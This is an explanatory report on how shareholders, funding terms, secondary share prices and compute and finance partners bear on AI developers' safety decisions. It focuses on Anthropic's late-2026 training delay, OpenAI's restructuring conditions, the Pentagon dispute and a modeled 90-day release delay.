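The rise in Anthropic's share price may still affect the company's later decisions. Its managers now know that they can announce a delay without the price falling immediately, which may make the next delay easier to approve, even if the rise had nothing to do with safety. The rise could also mislead them about how investors would react in a worse month.

### Whether investors already knew about the delay

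A share price should not respond to news that investors already have. If the delay Amodei announced in November is the one Anthropic described in its October prospectus, investors had known about the main decision for five weeks, and the $83 they paid should already have reflected its cost.

Both descriptions concern the pretraining of a new frontier model and give the security of its weights as a reason, and "more than a month" is compatible with "at least six weeks". Anthropic was also selling shares until 19 November. If it had already decided to postpone a training run due that month, buyers would have wanted to know, and it could have included the sentence in the prospectus to tell them.

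In its October prospectus, Anthropic wrote as though the delay had already happened, but the training run that Amodei described was not due to start until November. Amodei called the decision recent and gave alignment as a second reason for it, while press accounts of the prospectus do not mention alignment as a reason. Radar Digital notes that Anthropic did not date the delay in the prospectus or name the model. The wording slightly favours two separate delays but is not conclusive.

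If there was only one delay, the news on 30 November was its exact length, the possibility of an extension and the other measures in the essay. Investors could have bid up the shares because these details were milder than they had feared. If there were two delays, investors learned that Anthropic had postponed training twice in a fairly short time. That should have made them expect more delays and reduced the share price further. The rise would be more surprising in that case, but no easier to attribute to the delay.

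Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus suggests that the announcement contained some news. He had concluded in October that Anthropic would not pace itself alone, but a month later the company announced that it was doing so, at least for six weeks.

### How much Anthropic gave up

The delay was long by the standards of the race Amodei described. If Anthropic is three months ahead of a rival, a six-week delay is half its lead. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News. At that rate, six weeks of lost progress in late 2026 equals about three months of progress in 2025.

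But Anthropic probably did not lose six weeks of progress. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The effect could be this small because researchers can keep improving their methods while a training run waits, and then train a better model. If commercially useful capabilities also arrive just three days late, the earlier formula gives a cost of about 0.08 percent of the company's value, or $1.4 billion, which investors could reasonably ignore.

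The delay's stated purpose was to have better security and alignment in place before the next model existed, and six weeks of extra work on both could be worthwhile even if that model arrives almost on time. But because the postponement is so short, investors had little reason to punish Anthropic for it, which makes the case a poor test of market discipline.

The training delay barely affected current revenue, but the pause in general releases probably had a more immediate cost. The pause received less attention, although it is closer to the kind of sacrifice investors would be expected to resist. Constantin reports that some launches were delayed, but not how much revenue Anthropic lost.

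The delay's effect on computing costs is uncertain. Anthropic had committed $900.9 billion to infrastructure by the time of its listing, according to EconoTimes, and a pause does not cancel those contracts. But Mowshowitz expects the company to need still more computing power, so it should easily find other uses for the spare chips.

Some readers wondered whether Anthropic was giving anything up. Under StanislavKrym's post, one commenter asked whether the company might have just finished pretraining some models and would spend the six weeks on later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that if Anthropic were using the announcement as cover to keep racing, someone inside the company would probably expose it. Neither had evidence from inside the company. The transfer of more than 100 technical staff, including senior leaders, is harder to explain as part of a normal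 training cycle.

The loss also depends on what rivals do during the delay. A third commenter wrote that OpenAI had slowed down by about as much that autumn because of its own safety problems. If so, Anthropic may have lost little ground to its closest competitor. Google DeepMind showed no sign of slowing down. According to Constantin, the day before Amodei's essay, it credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

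Anthropic could afford the delay better than most developers. Mowshowitz calculated from the prospectus that it had $131 billion on hand before the offering, which raised another $81 billion. It did not need to raise more money from investors soon, and the evidence from workplace injuries suggests that companies short of cash are the most likely to cut safety. OpenAI, which was struggling to complete a funding round that week, would have taken a greater risk by announcing the same delay.

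Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, was cautious about Amodei's claim that Anthropic has often given up revenue for its mission. He thinks the company sometimes does the right thing at the expense of its near-term interests, sometimes doesn't, and in some cases has little choice. The November delay was voluntary if no incident prompted it, but Anthropic gave up fairly little by delaying.

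Extending the delay in January would test investors' patience better than the first six weeks did. The shares would have traded for about 30 trading days by the start of January, and investors could no longer treat the delay as a single short interruption. A longer wait would also make it harder for the company to keep its researchers' progress from slowing.

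## Funding terms and secondary share prices before a listing

Anthropic had no daily share price until its listing in November 2026, and OpenAI still has none. Shareholders in a private company can seldom sell quickly when they dislike a decision. They have more influence when the company needs money, because they can insist on a lower share price or attach conditions. They can also talk to its managers at any time. Outsiders see little of this, so the evidence comes mostly from published terms and investors who spoke to journalists.

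### What investors can ask for

In February 2026 Anthropic raised about $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. As with a listed company, a somewhat lower price would have cost existing shareholders little, and the greater danger was that investors would refuse to buy. Eric Ries, an entrepreneur who has advised Amodei on governance, told The Information that Anthropic's need for chips and data centres "gives investors tremendous power because you have to keep them happy" (Weinberg, Palazzolo and Efrati, *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic's Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley*, 2026).

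Investors also negotiate terms. They usually buy preferred shares, which give them the right to take their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything if the company closes or is sold at a low price. This right is called a liquidation preference. Suppose an investor pays $10 billion for 5 percent of a developer, and a rival later buys the whole company for $50 billion. The investor's 5 percent would be worth $2.5 billion, but the preference lets the investor take $10 billion, which leaves less for ordinary shareholders such as the staff.

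Investors who distrust a company's management can demand a liquidation preference of two or three times what they paid. *Anthropic IPO*, a company profile by the private-share marketplace Forge, lists a preference of one times the investment for both the February round and the next one in May. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon reached its height between the two rounds, so the company apparently did not have to accept a harsher preference afterwards.

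Large investors often receive a seat on the board, regular financial information and a veto over some decisions, such as issuing shares that rank above their own. A board seat gives an investor less influence at Anthropic, where the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect the majority of the board. Information may matter more, because an investor who hears of a planned delay before the public does can object while managers can still drop it quietly.

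Investors can promise a large sum but pay part of it later, only if the company meets conditions. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that $20 billion of Amazon's promised investment in Anthropic depends on commercial milestones. On such terms, a developer that withholds a model could lose part of its promised funding as well as the model's sales.

### The conditions on OpenAI's money

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled and that capped investors' returns. When the nonprofit's board briefly dismissed Altman in November 2023, investors learned that they had little say.

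In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. According to press reports, the investors gave it two years to become a for-profit company and remove the cap on their returns. If it failed, they could ask for their money back or renegotiate the valuation. OpenAI reportedly expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024, so it would probably have spent the $6.6 billion well before the deadline. To repay the investors, it would have had to raise money from new ones just after failing to restructure as agreed.

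SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, set a shorter deadline for a much larger sum. In April 2025, it announced an agreement to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI at a valuation of $300 billion, with $10 billion due that month and the rest in December. Other investors would supply a quarter of the total. If OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025, SoftBank could cut the total to $20 billion. Together, the two agreements put $26.6 billion at risk.

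OpenAI's first restructuring plan, in December 2024, would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. Former employees and charities objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware had the legal power to intervene. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, about two months before SoftBank's deadline, and SoftBank paid the remaining $22.5 billion of its investment in December.

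Investors therefore got rid of the cap on their returns, but the nonprofit kept control. The deadlines gave OpenAI a strong reason to restructure quickly, while public officials limited how far it could go. It is harder to judge whether investors forced the change. OpenAI's managers had been discussing a restructuring before the October 2024 round and wanted to raise far more money than investors were likely to provide under a cap, so they may have accepted the conditions gladly.

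These funding terms affected who would make later safety decisions and with what incentives, though they did not delay a model or make one less safe. A nonprofit board can more easily reject a profitable release if investors have no right to withdraw billions of dollars. Investors used that right to seek a new structure, and they could use it to seek other changes.

According to The Information, OpenAI's safety team, which then included Amodei, delayed Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019 by several months. The team was concerned that GPT-3, which OpenAI had not yet trained, might match human abilities across most tasks.

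### Investors who wanted less talk of danger

By August 2026 Anthropic was preparing to list. One fund manager who had met the company told The Information that some large investors wished its chief executive, Dario Amodei, would "stop scaring everyone". Some existing shareholders had complained in private chats that his support for regulation was hurting Anthropic and the technology industry, and thought they had little influence on him.

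At a meeting with investors and advisers earlier in the year, a director suggested a campaign to win people over by promoting benefits such as new medicines. Amodei rejected the idea, replying that "the stakes here are more existential." In July, Anthropic ran a television advertisement during the World Cup that included a row of tombstones.

Some accounts of the report added that investors wanted Amodei to talk more about profit. That wording appears in a Chinese retelling, 量子位's *Anthropic CEO整天神神叨叨，投资人受不了了* (roughly, "Anthropic's CEO keeps talking about doom, and investors have had enough"). The investors The Information quoted complained about fear and regulation, although one had noted before investing that Amodei did not seem to care about making money, and listed this as a risk.

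Gavin Baker, who runs the investment firm Atreides Management, made a similar complaint on the *All-In* podcast and on X, arguing that Amodei's warnings had helped turn the public against AI, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Says He’s Not an AI Pessimist*. He also thought the warnings had strengthened opposition to data centres and that the head of such an important company should speak better of its industry, according to 字母榜's *Anthropic拿出3208亿，这是为AI灭世论“买单”吗？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on Anthropic's warnings and its listing.

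Amodei replied on X on 15 August. He agreed that the public had a negative view of AI but blamed long-standing distrust of companies and governments. According to *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* (Constantin, 2026), he did not accept that his message had been too negative. He thought curing cancer would restore trust but advertising would not. Until Anthropic had such results, he preferred to be honest about the risks.

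He may still have adjusted his message. Amodei had once predicted that AI could eliminate half of white-collar jobs, but by August he was describing it as a way to multiply output. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) notes that Altman's message changed in a similar way as both companies moved towards listings. At an investor day in October, according to 字母榜, Amodei stressed safety but did not mention human extinction. Investors may have influenced him, or he may have changed his mind about jobs and chosen a topic that suited the audience. He had not stopped raising safety concerns, since he had called for slower development in September, and the prospectus warned of existential risk.

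It isn't clear that the warnings made investors less willing to buy. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the rating agency S&P, said in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026) that the end of civilisation does not necessarily come up in his meetings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the warnings might even help sales, because companies and governments would feel obliged to spend on AI to defend themselves. But the investor Paul Kedrosky reported that some people feared the warnings would lead the White House to take a stake in the company and dilute their shares.

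Slowing growth seems to have worried investors more. After Anthropic reported at its investor day that quarterly revenue growth had slowed from about 145 percent to 45 percent, some attendees discussed lowering their valuation of the company to $1.5 trillion, according to 字母榜.

A developer could agree to a request that its chief executive talk less about danger and still test its models just as carefully. But public warnings can build support for regulation, and they make it embarrassing for a company to abandon its own precautions.

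In the few known cases where money conflicted directly with Anthropic's principles, the company sometimes put its principles first and sometimes the money. In 2025 its finance team complained that filters meant to catch conversations about biological weapons were reducing profit margins, and Amodei kept the filters. But Anthropic accepted investment from Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, although Amodei had written that AI should help democracies weaken autocracies. In an internal message, he explained that refusing to let any bad person benefit was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". Early in 2026 the company also withdrew a promise not to release models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, attributed that change to competitors, and there is not enough evidence to blame investors for it.

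### How secondary prices form

Between funding rounds, secondary sales are the best evidence of what outsiders would pay for a private company's shares, but their prices are much less reliable than stock exchange prices.

The company can usually block a sale. Anthropic warned that it would treat any transfer of its stock, or of an interest in it, as void without its approval, and Forge does not arrange trades without the company's consent. This reduces the number of shares for sale, and holders may not want to sell anyway. In the spring of 2026, according to Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic*, buyers inundated Anthropic's shareholders with offers, but few wanted to sell. A price from a handful of sales to the keenest buyers can be far above what the rest of the shares would fetch, and investors who think it is too high have almost no way to bet against it.

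Many buyers own shares indirectly through a special-purpose vehicle, a company or partnership that holds them for a group of investors. If the vehicle buys at a valuation of $900 billion and adds a 10 percent fee, its investors pay as though the developer were worth $990 billion. They also have little direct contact with the developer. The same is true of those who invest through larger funds. New York City's public pension funds, for example, had about $7 million in Anthropic through private equity. In October 2026 the official who oversees the pension funds asked Anthropic to suspend its listing, citing the company's own warnings about AI, but Anthropic went ahead.

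Quoted prices can be weeks old. Suppose a share sells for $500 on 1 March, the company refuses a large contract on 10 March, and the next share sells for $520 on 1 April, after news of rapid growth. The refusal might have reduced the share's value by $40 and the growth raised it by $60, but anyone looking at the two sales would see only a gain of $20. Forge's indicative price is an estimate based on recent transactions, investors' bids and other data, so it may change without a sale or stay the same when investors' opinions have changed.

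Employees generally own ordinary shares, which should sell for less than the preferred shares in a funding round because they have no liquidation preference. The round's valuation doesn't reflect this difference, because it applies the price of the newest shares to all shares.

As a result, a company's shares can have several very different prices at almost the same time. In April 2026 Anthropic organised a tender offer in which staff could sell shares at a valuation of $350 billion. Smalera (2026), in *Anthropic's tender priced at $350B. The market said $1T*, reports that investors were soon offering to invest at $800 billion and that Forge's figure had passed $1 trillion by early May. Smalera argues that outsiders learn little from a tender price because the company chooses both the buyers and the price. He writes for Augment, which earns money from trading in private shares and has an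 interest in making secondary prices look informative. The tender price also dated from the February round, before Anthropic announced a large increase in revenue, so part of the gap reflected new information.

Secondary prices can affect the next funding round. A high price gives the company a figure to quote in negotiations, and new investors will pay more if they expect to resell at a profit. A low price lets investors ask why they should pay the company more than they would pay an employee for shares. Anthropic's May round valued it at $965 billion, close to Forge's figure, but the same revenue news could have produced both. The connection is loose at best. Pulse 2.0 reported that few secondary buyers in the spring would match even the price of OpenAI's last round, yet in November OpenAI raised $11 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation, though it then struggled to raise more.

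### The Pentagon dispute

The Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses of Claude, and Anthropic would not drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. On 27 February 2026, two weeks after Anthropic closed its funding round at a $380 billion valuation, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

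Anthropic could afford to lose the military contract, which was reportedly worth about $200 million, or 1 percent of its annual revenue. Its investors were more worried about the designation. Hegseth said every government contractor would have to stop using Claude in any part of its business, while Anthropic argued that the law covered only defence contracts. By early March, Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $19 billion. About 80 percent of that, or roughly $15 billion, came from businesses, some of which also supplied the military.

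Investors responded mostly in private. The venture capital firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted Anthropic's executives, and some investors approached people they knew in the Trump administration, according to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026). Investors told the company they supported it but wanted a settlement. Some were frustrated that Amodei had antagonised officials, and one person called it "an ego and diplomacy problem."

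*Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, declined to take Anthropic's side when the dispute came up in a meeting with Hegseth. Other investors said nothing in public, but their silence is weak evidence of disapproval, because one feared making matters worse and another was following a request from Anthropic.

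Mathews (2026), in *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, interviewed six Anthropic investors and found them divided. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with the company's position. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected it but thought Anthropic had to be realistic about what America's adversaries were building. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the dispute to help the business and thought Anthropic had done the right thing even if it didn't help. The six were a small sample of the roughly 270 investors Anthropic had at the time, and the largest shareholders had much more influence than most of the others.

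Anthropic kept its restrictions. Some investors told Reuters that Amodei could not be seen to surrender without alienating employees and the customers who had come to Claude because of his stance. Investors who might otherwise have pressed him to concede therefore had a financial reason not to press him.

Anthropic sued in March and told the court that hundreds of millions of dollars of near-term revenue were at risk. Smalera (2026), in *Anthropic's $380B valuation has a new problem*, thought the main question for owners of secondary shares was whether business customers would pause their spending, but did not report a fall in the share price. The legal risk was still unresolved when investors bought shares in May. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's supply chain risk designation, with one judge dissenting, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply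 chain risk label on Anthropic*.

### The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

In April Anthropic limited a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because it was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Those organisations could use it to repair their own systems before attackers had anything similar. Masnick, who writes for the technology site Techdirt, said people saw the announcement as either suitable caution or marketing hype. In June the company released Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, to the public.

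Secondary prices rose sharply in the weeks after the restriction. Pulse 2.0 attributes the rise to rapid revenue growth and to buyers' fear of missing out. The restriction may also have contributed, since a model too dangerous to sell freely must also be powerful. Singh made a similar argument about Anthropic's warnings in September. If investors thought this way, they were paying for the model's abilities, and restricting a mediocre model would not raise a developer's share price.

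The restriction probably cost too little to be visible in Anthropic's valuation, which was moving by hundreds of billions of dollars in secondary trading. Suppose it delayed a third of the company's future cash flow by two months, which is a high estimate because some customers had access. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the loss would be about 0.55 percent of the company's value, or $5 billion at the May valuation.

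### How much revenue growth explains

According to Forge, new investors paid $259.14 a share in February and $589.01 in May, a rise of 127 percent. The price rose even though both safety decisions were public by May. These prices are not comparable with the $83 offer price because the company had about a tenth as many shares then as at its listing.

But Anthropic's annual revenue rate had also more than doubled, from $14 billion in February to over $30 billion in April. If the share price had risen in proportion to revenue, it would have reached $555 at a rate of $30 billion. A rate of about $32 billion would account for the whole rise in the share price.

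By August outside estimates put the revenue rate at $70 billion, so it was probably well above $32 billion by late May. Investors would then have been paying less for each dollar of revenue than in February, as they often do when a company grows, because it cannot keep doubling every few months. The Pentagon dispute could also explain some of the difference. If investors had expected Anthropic to lose 5 percent of its business permanently because of the dispute, the share price without it would have been about $620, and a revenue rate of $33.5 billion would have been enough to justify that. The May round therefore rules out a collapse in investors' confidence but not a loss of tens of billions of dollars.

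Anthropic's safety decisions may also have contributed to the revenue growth that investors were rewarding. After the break with the Pentagon, Claude became the most downloaded app in Apple's store, and Anthropic had a record day for new users. Even if those users stayed and paid, they probably added little to growth, because most of the revenue came from businesses, and the annual rate had already risen from $14 billion to $19 billion by 4 March, less than a week after Trump's order.

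OpenAI is a rough comparison. It signed an agreement with the Pentagon, but its secondary shares still attracted little demand that spring, so buyers evidently did not value good relations with the military above everything else. The most likely reason they preferred Anthropic's shares is that the company was growing faster.

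## Cloud, chip and finance partners

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from a few very large companies, several of which also own shares in the two developers. While an ordinary shareholder who dislikes a safety decision can sell their shares, a partner can also charge more for computing power, offer less of it in the next contract, promote a rival's model to its own customers or hold back money it has promised.

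### Partners with several roles

Amazon owns part of Anthropic, rents computing power to it, sells Claude to its own cloud customers and develops competing models. Google and Microsoft have similar roles. In a draft of its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that these companies' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Anthropic added that its business could suffer if a supplier gave it less computing power, raised the price or ended a contract.

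The partners have little formal control over Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), "strategic business partners" are the main holders of its Class N shares, which have almost no voting rights. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains that agreements also limit Amazon to 12 percent of the company and Google to 14.99 percent, although each can waive its own limit. Any pressure would therefore come through contracts and funding.

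OpenAI and Anthropic account for about 89 percent of the $1.57 trillion in signed computing contracts counted in AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). The table combines AIStockWire's figures for OpenAI with the minimum payments in Anthropic's November filing, as reported in Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026).

| Partner | Investment in developers | Computing contracts |
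|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Anthropic stake carried at $238.7 billion; up to $50 billion promised to OpenAI | At least $110.0 billion from Anthropic; about $138 billion from OpenAI |
| Google | Up to 14.99 percent of Anthropic | At least $121.3 billion from Anthropic |
| Microsoft | About 27 percent of OpenAI in October 2025; up to $5 billion promised to Anthropic | $250 billion from OpenAI; at least $44.9 billion from Anthropic |
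| Nvidia | Up to $10 billion promised to Anthropic; also an investor in OpenAI | Sells chips mostly through cloud companies |
| Oracle | No large stake | About $300 billion from OpenAI |
| CoreWeave | No large stake | Rents computing power to both |
| SoftBank | About 11 percent of OpenAI at the end of 2025 | Shares the cost of OpenAI's Stargate data centres |

Partners differ greatly in how much they depend on a developer's orders. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the yearly value of Anthropic's contracts with each supplier's total revenue. The contracts equaled 1.5 percent of revenue at Amazon, 2.1 percent at Microsoft and 4.1 percent at Alphabet, but 39 percent at the chip company Broadcom and 63 percent at SpaceX. Amazon's stake in Anthropic is worth more than twice what Anthropic has agreed to spend with Amazon over ten years. Amazon should therefore worry more about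 Anthropic's share price than about its orders, and the reverse should be true of SpaceX.

SpaceX also has an unusually simple way to put pressure on Anthropic, because it can end their computing agreements. Zinner reports that Anthropic's payments to SpaceX should reach about $3.1 billion a month in December 2026, compared with the $1.25 billion reported before the listing. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. SpaceX, which develops the rival Grok models, could then take away a large part of Anthropic's computing power within months without giving a reason. The threat is less credible because SpaceX would lose one of its largest customers.

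There is no well-documented case of a partner using its contracts to stop a safety delay. The best-known intervention by a partner was Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff in November 2023, which followed the dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive rather than a safety delay.

### Conditions on partners' money

Some funding agreements could penalise a developer for delaying a model even if nobody at the partner company objects to the delay. In March 2026 Google agreed to buy about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares and to provide up to $20 billion more by the end of 2030. Access to the second sum depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous 12 months. If Anthropic withheld a model and missed the revenue target, Google could defer the money when Anthropic was already earning less than planned.

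Anthropic says it has always exceeded these targets. But according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), the figures are blacked out in the public copy of the agreement, so outsiders cannot tell how large a fall in revenue would matter.

Amazon has promised Anthropic up to $15 billion more, in installments of $5 billion. Zinner reports that each installment depends on a milestone for computing capacity rather than on sales. Holding back a finished model would not by itself stop these payments, but expanding computing capacity more slowly could.

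Amazon also attached conditions to $35 billion of the $50 billion it promised to invest in OpenAI in February 2026, and agreed to pay the other $15 billion first. The conditions reportedly included a stock market listing or a major technical breakthrough. If a listing was one of them, Altman's decision not to take OpenAI public in 2026 may have delayed some of the money.

Partners sometimes invest in a developer that is about to become a much bigger customer. In November 2025, Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia promised up to $10 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. If the developer slows down, the investor's shares in it lose value and the investor's own sales grow more slowly.

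### How a long-term computing contract works

Data centres take years to build, so cloud companies want customers to commit before construction starts. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, an average of about $16.5 billion a year. If it spends less than the minimum, it must still pay the difference for capacity it did not use.

Anthropic's agreement with Amazon works the same way, and Anthropic must also pay Microsoft a minimum amount whether or not it uses the capacity. It can end any of the three agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach, though it can also cancel any capacity that Microsoft has not delivered.

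By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). In the first half of the year, it had spent only $482 million on its own property and equipment. Other companies own the leased buildings and chips, and can raise money for them by borrowing against Anthropic's promise to pay rent.

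Augment reports that in one such deal, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging about $36 billion of debt in June. A company set up for the purpose would buy Google's specialised AI chips and lease them to Anthropic, and Broadcom would cover some of the lenders' losses if the chips lost too much value. The lenders would care whether Anthropic could keep paying its rent, so they would have little reason to object to a delay that left its finances sound.

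Broadcom has also agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes, a form of IOU, in place of rent that Anthropic owes it. Rijo reports that the notes normally carry 9 percent interest, which is added to the debt rather than paid in cash. The rate is 13 percent for notes issued while Anthropic is in breach of certain terms. If Anthropic deferred $2 billion of rent for 90 days at 9 percent, it would owe about $44 million in interest. This makes a delay easier for Anthropic to survive, because it can postpone a large bill without asking new investors for money.

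Anthropic is at risk because it has made long-term commitments to its suppliers, while its own customers have made few to it. Many customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). By June, customers had contractually committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to pay for its commitments.

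### A 90-day delay at Anthropic

In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) suggests that before approving a launch, boards ask their finance chief to model a 90-day delay. Anthropic's filings are detailed enough for a rough version of that model.

Suppose Anthropic decides on 1 December 2026 to hold back a finished model for 90 days. It keeps selling its current models, cancels no contracts and loses no customers. Suppose also that quarterly revenue stays at its third-quarter level of $17 billion, and that the new model would have raised it by 30 percent, to about $22 billion.

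Anthropic then loses about $5 billion of revenue, while its computing bills hardly change. It had $69.8 billion of commitments due in the 12 months from 30 September, or about $17.2 billion for every 90 days if the payments are spread evenly. The bill for this period could be higher, since SpaceX alone may charge over $9 billion. Cancelling the SpaceX agreements would not help, because they require 90 days' notice, which is as long as the delay.

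Anthropic could clearly afford the delay. Its cash and short-term investments at the end of September, plus the money from the listing, came to about $213 billion, and the lost revenue is a little over 2 percent of that. Even if half of its existing revenue also disappeared for the 90 days, it would lose about $13.5 billion, or 6 percent of its reserves.

The cloud companies lose very little as suppliers, because Anthropic owes them minimum payments whether or not the model is on sale. On average, 90 days of these payments come to about $4.1 billion for Google, $2.7 billion for Amazon and $1.7 billion for Microsoft. Some of this money may arrive later if Anthropic uses less capacity now and pays the difference when the supplier settles the account.

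Amazon could lose more as a shareholder. By the earlier estimate, a three-month delay to all of Anthropic's earnings would lower its value by about 2.4 percent, so Amazon's stake would lose almost $6 billion. If only a third of Anthropic's value depended on the new model, the loss would be about $2 billion. Either loss is small for Amazon, but it may matter to the executives responsible for the investment.

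A chipmaker's loss depends on whether Anthropic also postpones its next order. If Anthropic postpones a $10 billion order by 90 days and no one else wants the chips, the chipmaker loses about $240 million from being paid late. The chipmaker loses nothing if another customer buys them at the same price. But investors may read a postponed order as a sign of weaker demand in later years, and the chipmaker's market value could then fall by far more than $240 million.

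The most important assumption is that existing customers stay. If 5 percent of them left permanently, Anthropic would lose about $3.4 billion a year in sales at its third-quarter rate, and its obligations to suppliers would not shrink.

A similar estimate for OpenAI would be mostly guesswork. The company has no public prospectus, and AIStockWire found no disclosed cancellation terms for most of OpenAI's $730.4 billion in contracts.

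### Partners' shares and news about OpenAI

News about OpenAI can move its suppliers' share prices. In December 2025 Bloomberg News reported that Oracle might finish some data centres for OpenAI up to a year late. Oracle said there were no delays at any sites it needed to meet its commitments. Its shares still fell 4.47 percent that day, according to Green in *Closing Bell*.

The Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange, fell 1.91 percent on the same day, so Oracle did about 2.6 percentage points worse. Comments by Broadcom's managers on an investor call had also hurt AI shares and may explain some of that gap. The reported delay was also Oracle's own. A supplier that finishes a building late has to wait for its revenue, whereas a developer that delays a model usually has to keep paying.

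In 2026, shares in several chip and cloud companies fell after a report that OpenAI had missed its internal targets for revenue and user growth. Nvidia fell 3.3 percent, Broadcom 4.2 percent and AMD 5.5 percent, and Oracle also fell, according to *Nvidia, Oracle and AMD slide as report of OpenAI stumbles*. These figures include any movement in the wider market. Investors seem to have feared that OpenAI would order less computing power or struggle to pay for what it had ordered.

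Both episodes were commercial disappointments, so they are evidence that partners are exposed to a developer's setbacks, but not that investors punish caution. A safety delay might worry investors less than a missed target, because weak sales suggest that customers want less AI than expected, while a developer can delay a model even when demand is strong. The reaction could be worse if investors took the delay as a warning about all frontier models.

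The falls still give partners a reason to care how a developer explains a delay. Oracle's shareholders had little information about the contracts behind its $300 billion of expected OpenAI business, and even a disputed report led some of them to sell. If a developer announces how long a delay will last and confirms its orders at the same time, its suppliers' investors have less to guess about.

### CoreWeave's debt

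A partner with a lot of debt, such as CoreWeave, has more reason than Amazon or Google to fear a delay. CoreWeave buys Nvidia's chips, installs them in data centres and rents them out. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, explained how it borrows in an interview replayed on the *All-In* podcast and transcribed in Chinese by 鲍 in *AI泡沫破了吗？* (roughly, "Has the AI bubble burst?"). When a customer such as Microsoft signs a contract, CoreWeave sets up a separate entity it calls a "box" to hold the contract, the chips and the data centre lease. Lenders finance the box, and the customer's payments into it cover the lease, electricity, interest and loan repayments before CoreWeave receives anything.

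Intrator said that CoreWeave recovers its costs after two and a half years of a five-year contract. The method works well while customers pay and interest rates are stable. But most of CoreWeave's prices are fixed, so it cannot pass on the cost if it has to borrow at a higher rate to fulfil a contract it has already signed.

On 14 October 2026 CoreWeave's shares fell about 15.5 percent. Bonds it had issued in April at 9.75 percent interest were trading at 81 cents on the dollar, which gave buyers a yield of more than 15 percent, according to MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market* (2026). The yearly cost of insuring $10 million of its debt against default had risen from about $547,000 at the end of June to $881,000. Later that week it reached about $1.2 million, according to Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing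 Boom* (2026), which quotes a Reuters report and puts the company's debt at about $50 billion.

On the podcast, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya calculated from the price of this insurance that CoreWeave had a 55 percent chance of defaulting within five years. That figure follows from the price if lenders would recover about 40 percent of their money in a default. It probably overstates the chance of default, because sellers of such insurance charge extra for bearing the risk.

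In *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*, Phillips and Peck (2026) thought the immediate cause of the fall was hard to identify. High inflation figures had pushed up interest rates that morning, and AI shares had been weak for days. Palihapitiya pointed to CoreWeave's dependence on three customers for 75 percent of its revenue and its need to raise another $35 billion for contracts it had already signed. Borrowing that sum at 15 percent, instead of CoreWeave's average rate of about 8.5 percent, would add almost $2.3 billion a year in interest. Nobody in these accounts attributed the fall to a safety decision.

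A delay could hurt an indebted partner such as CoreWeave. Suppose a developer asked CoreWeave to let it start renting a finished $10 billion data centre 90 days late. If CoreWeave had borrowed the whole cost, it would owe about $210 million in interest for those days at 8.5 percent, or $370 million at 15 percent, with no rent coming in. It would probably refuse or demand compensation. A company like Microsoft could agree much more easily because it can pay for data centres out of its profits.

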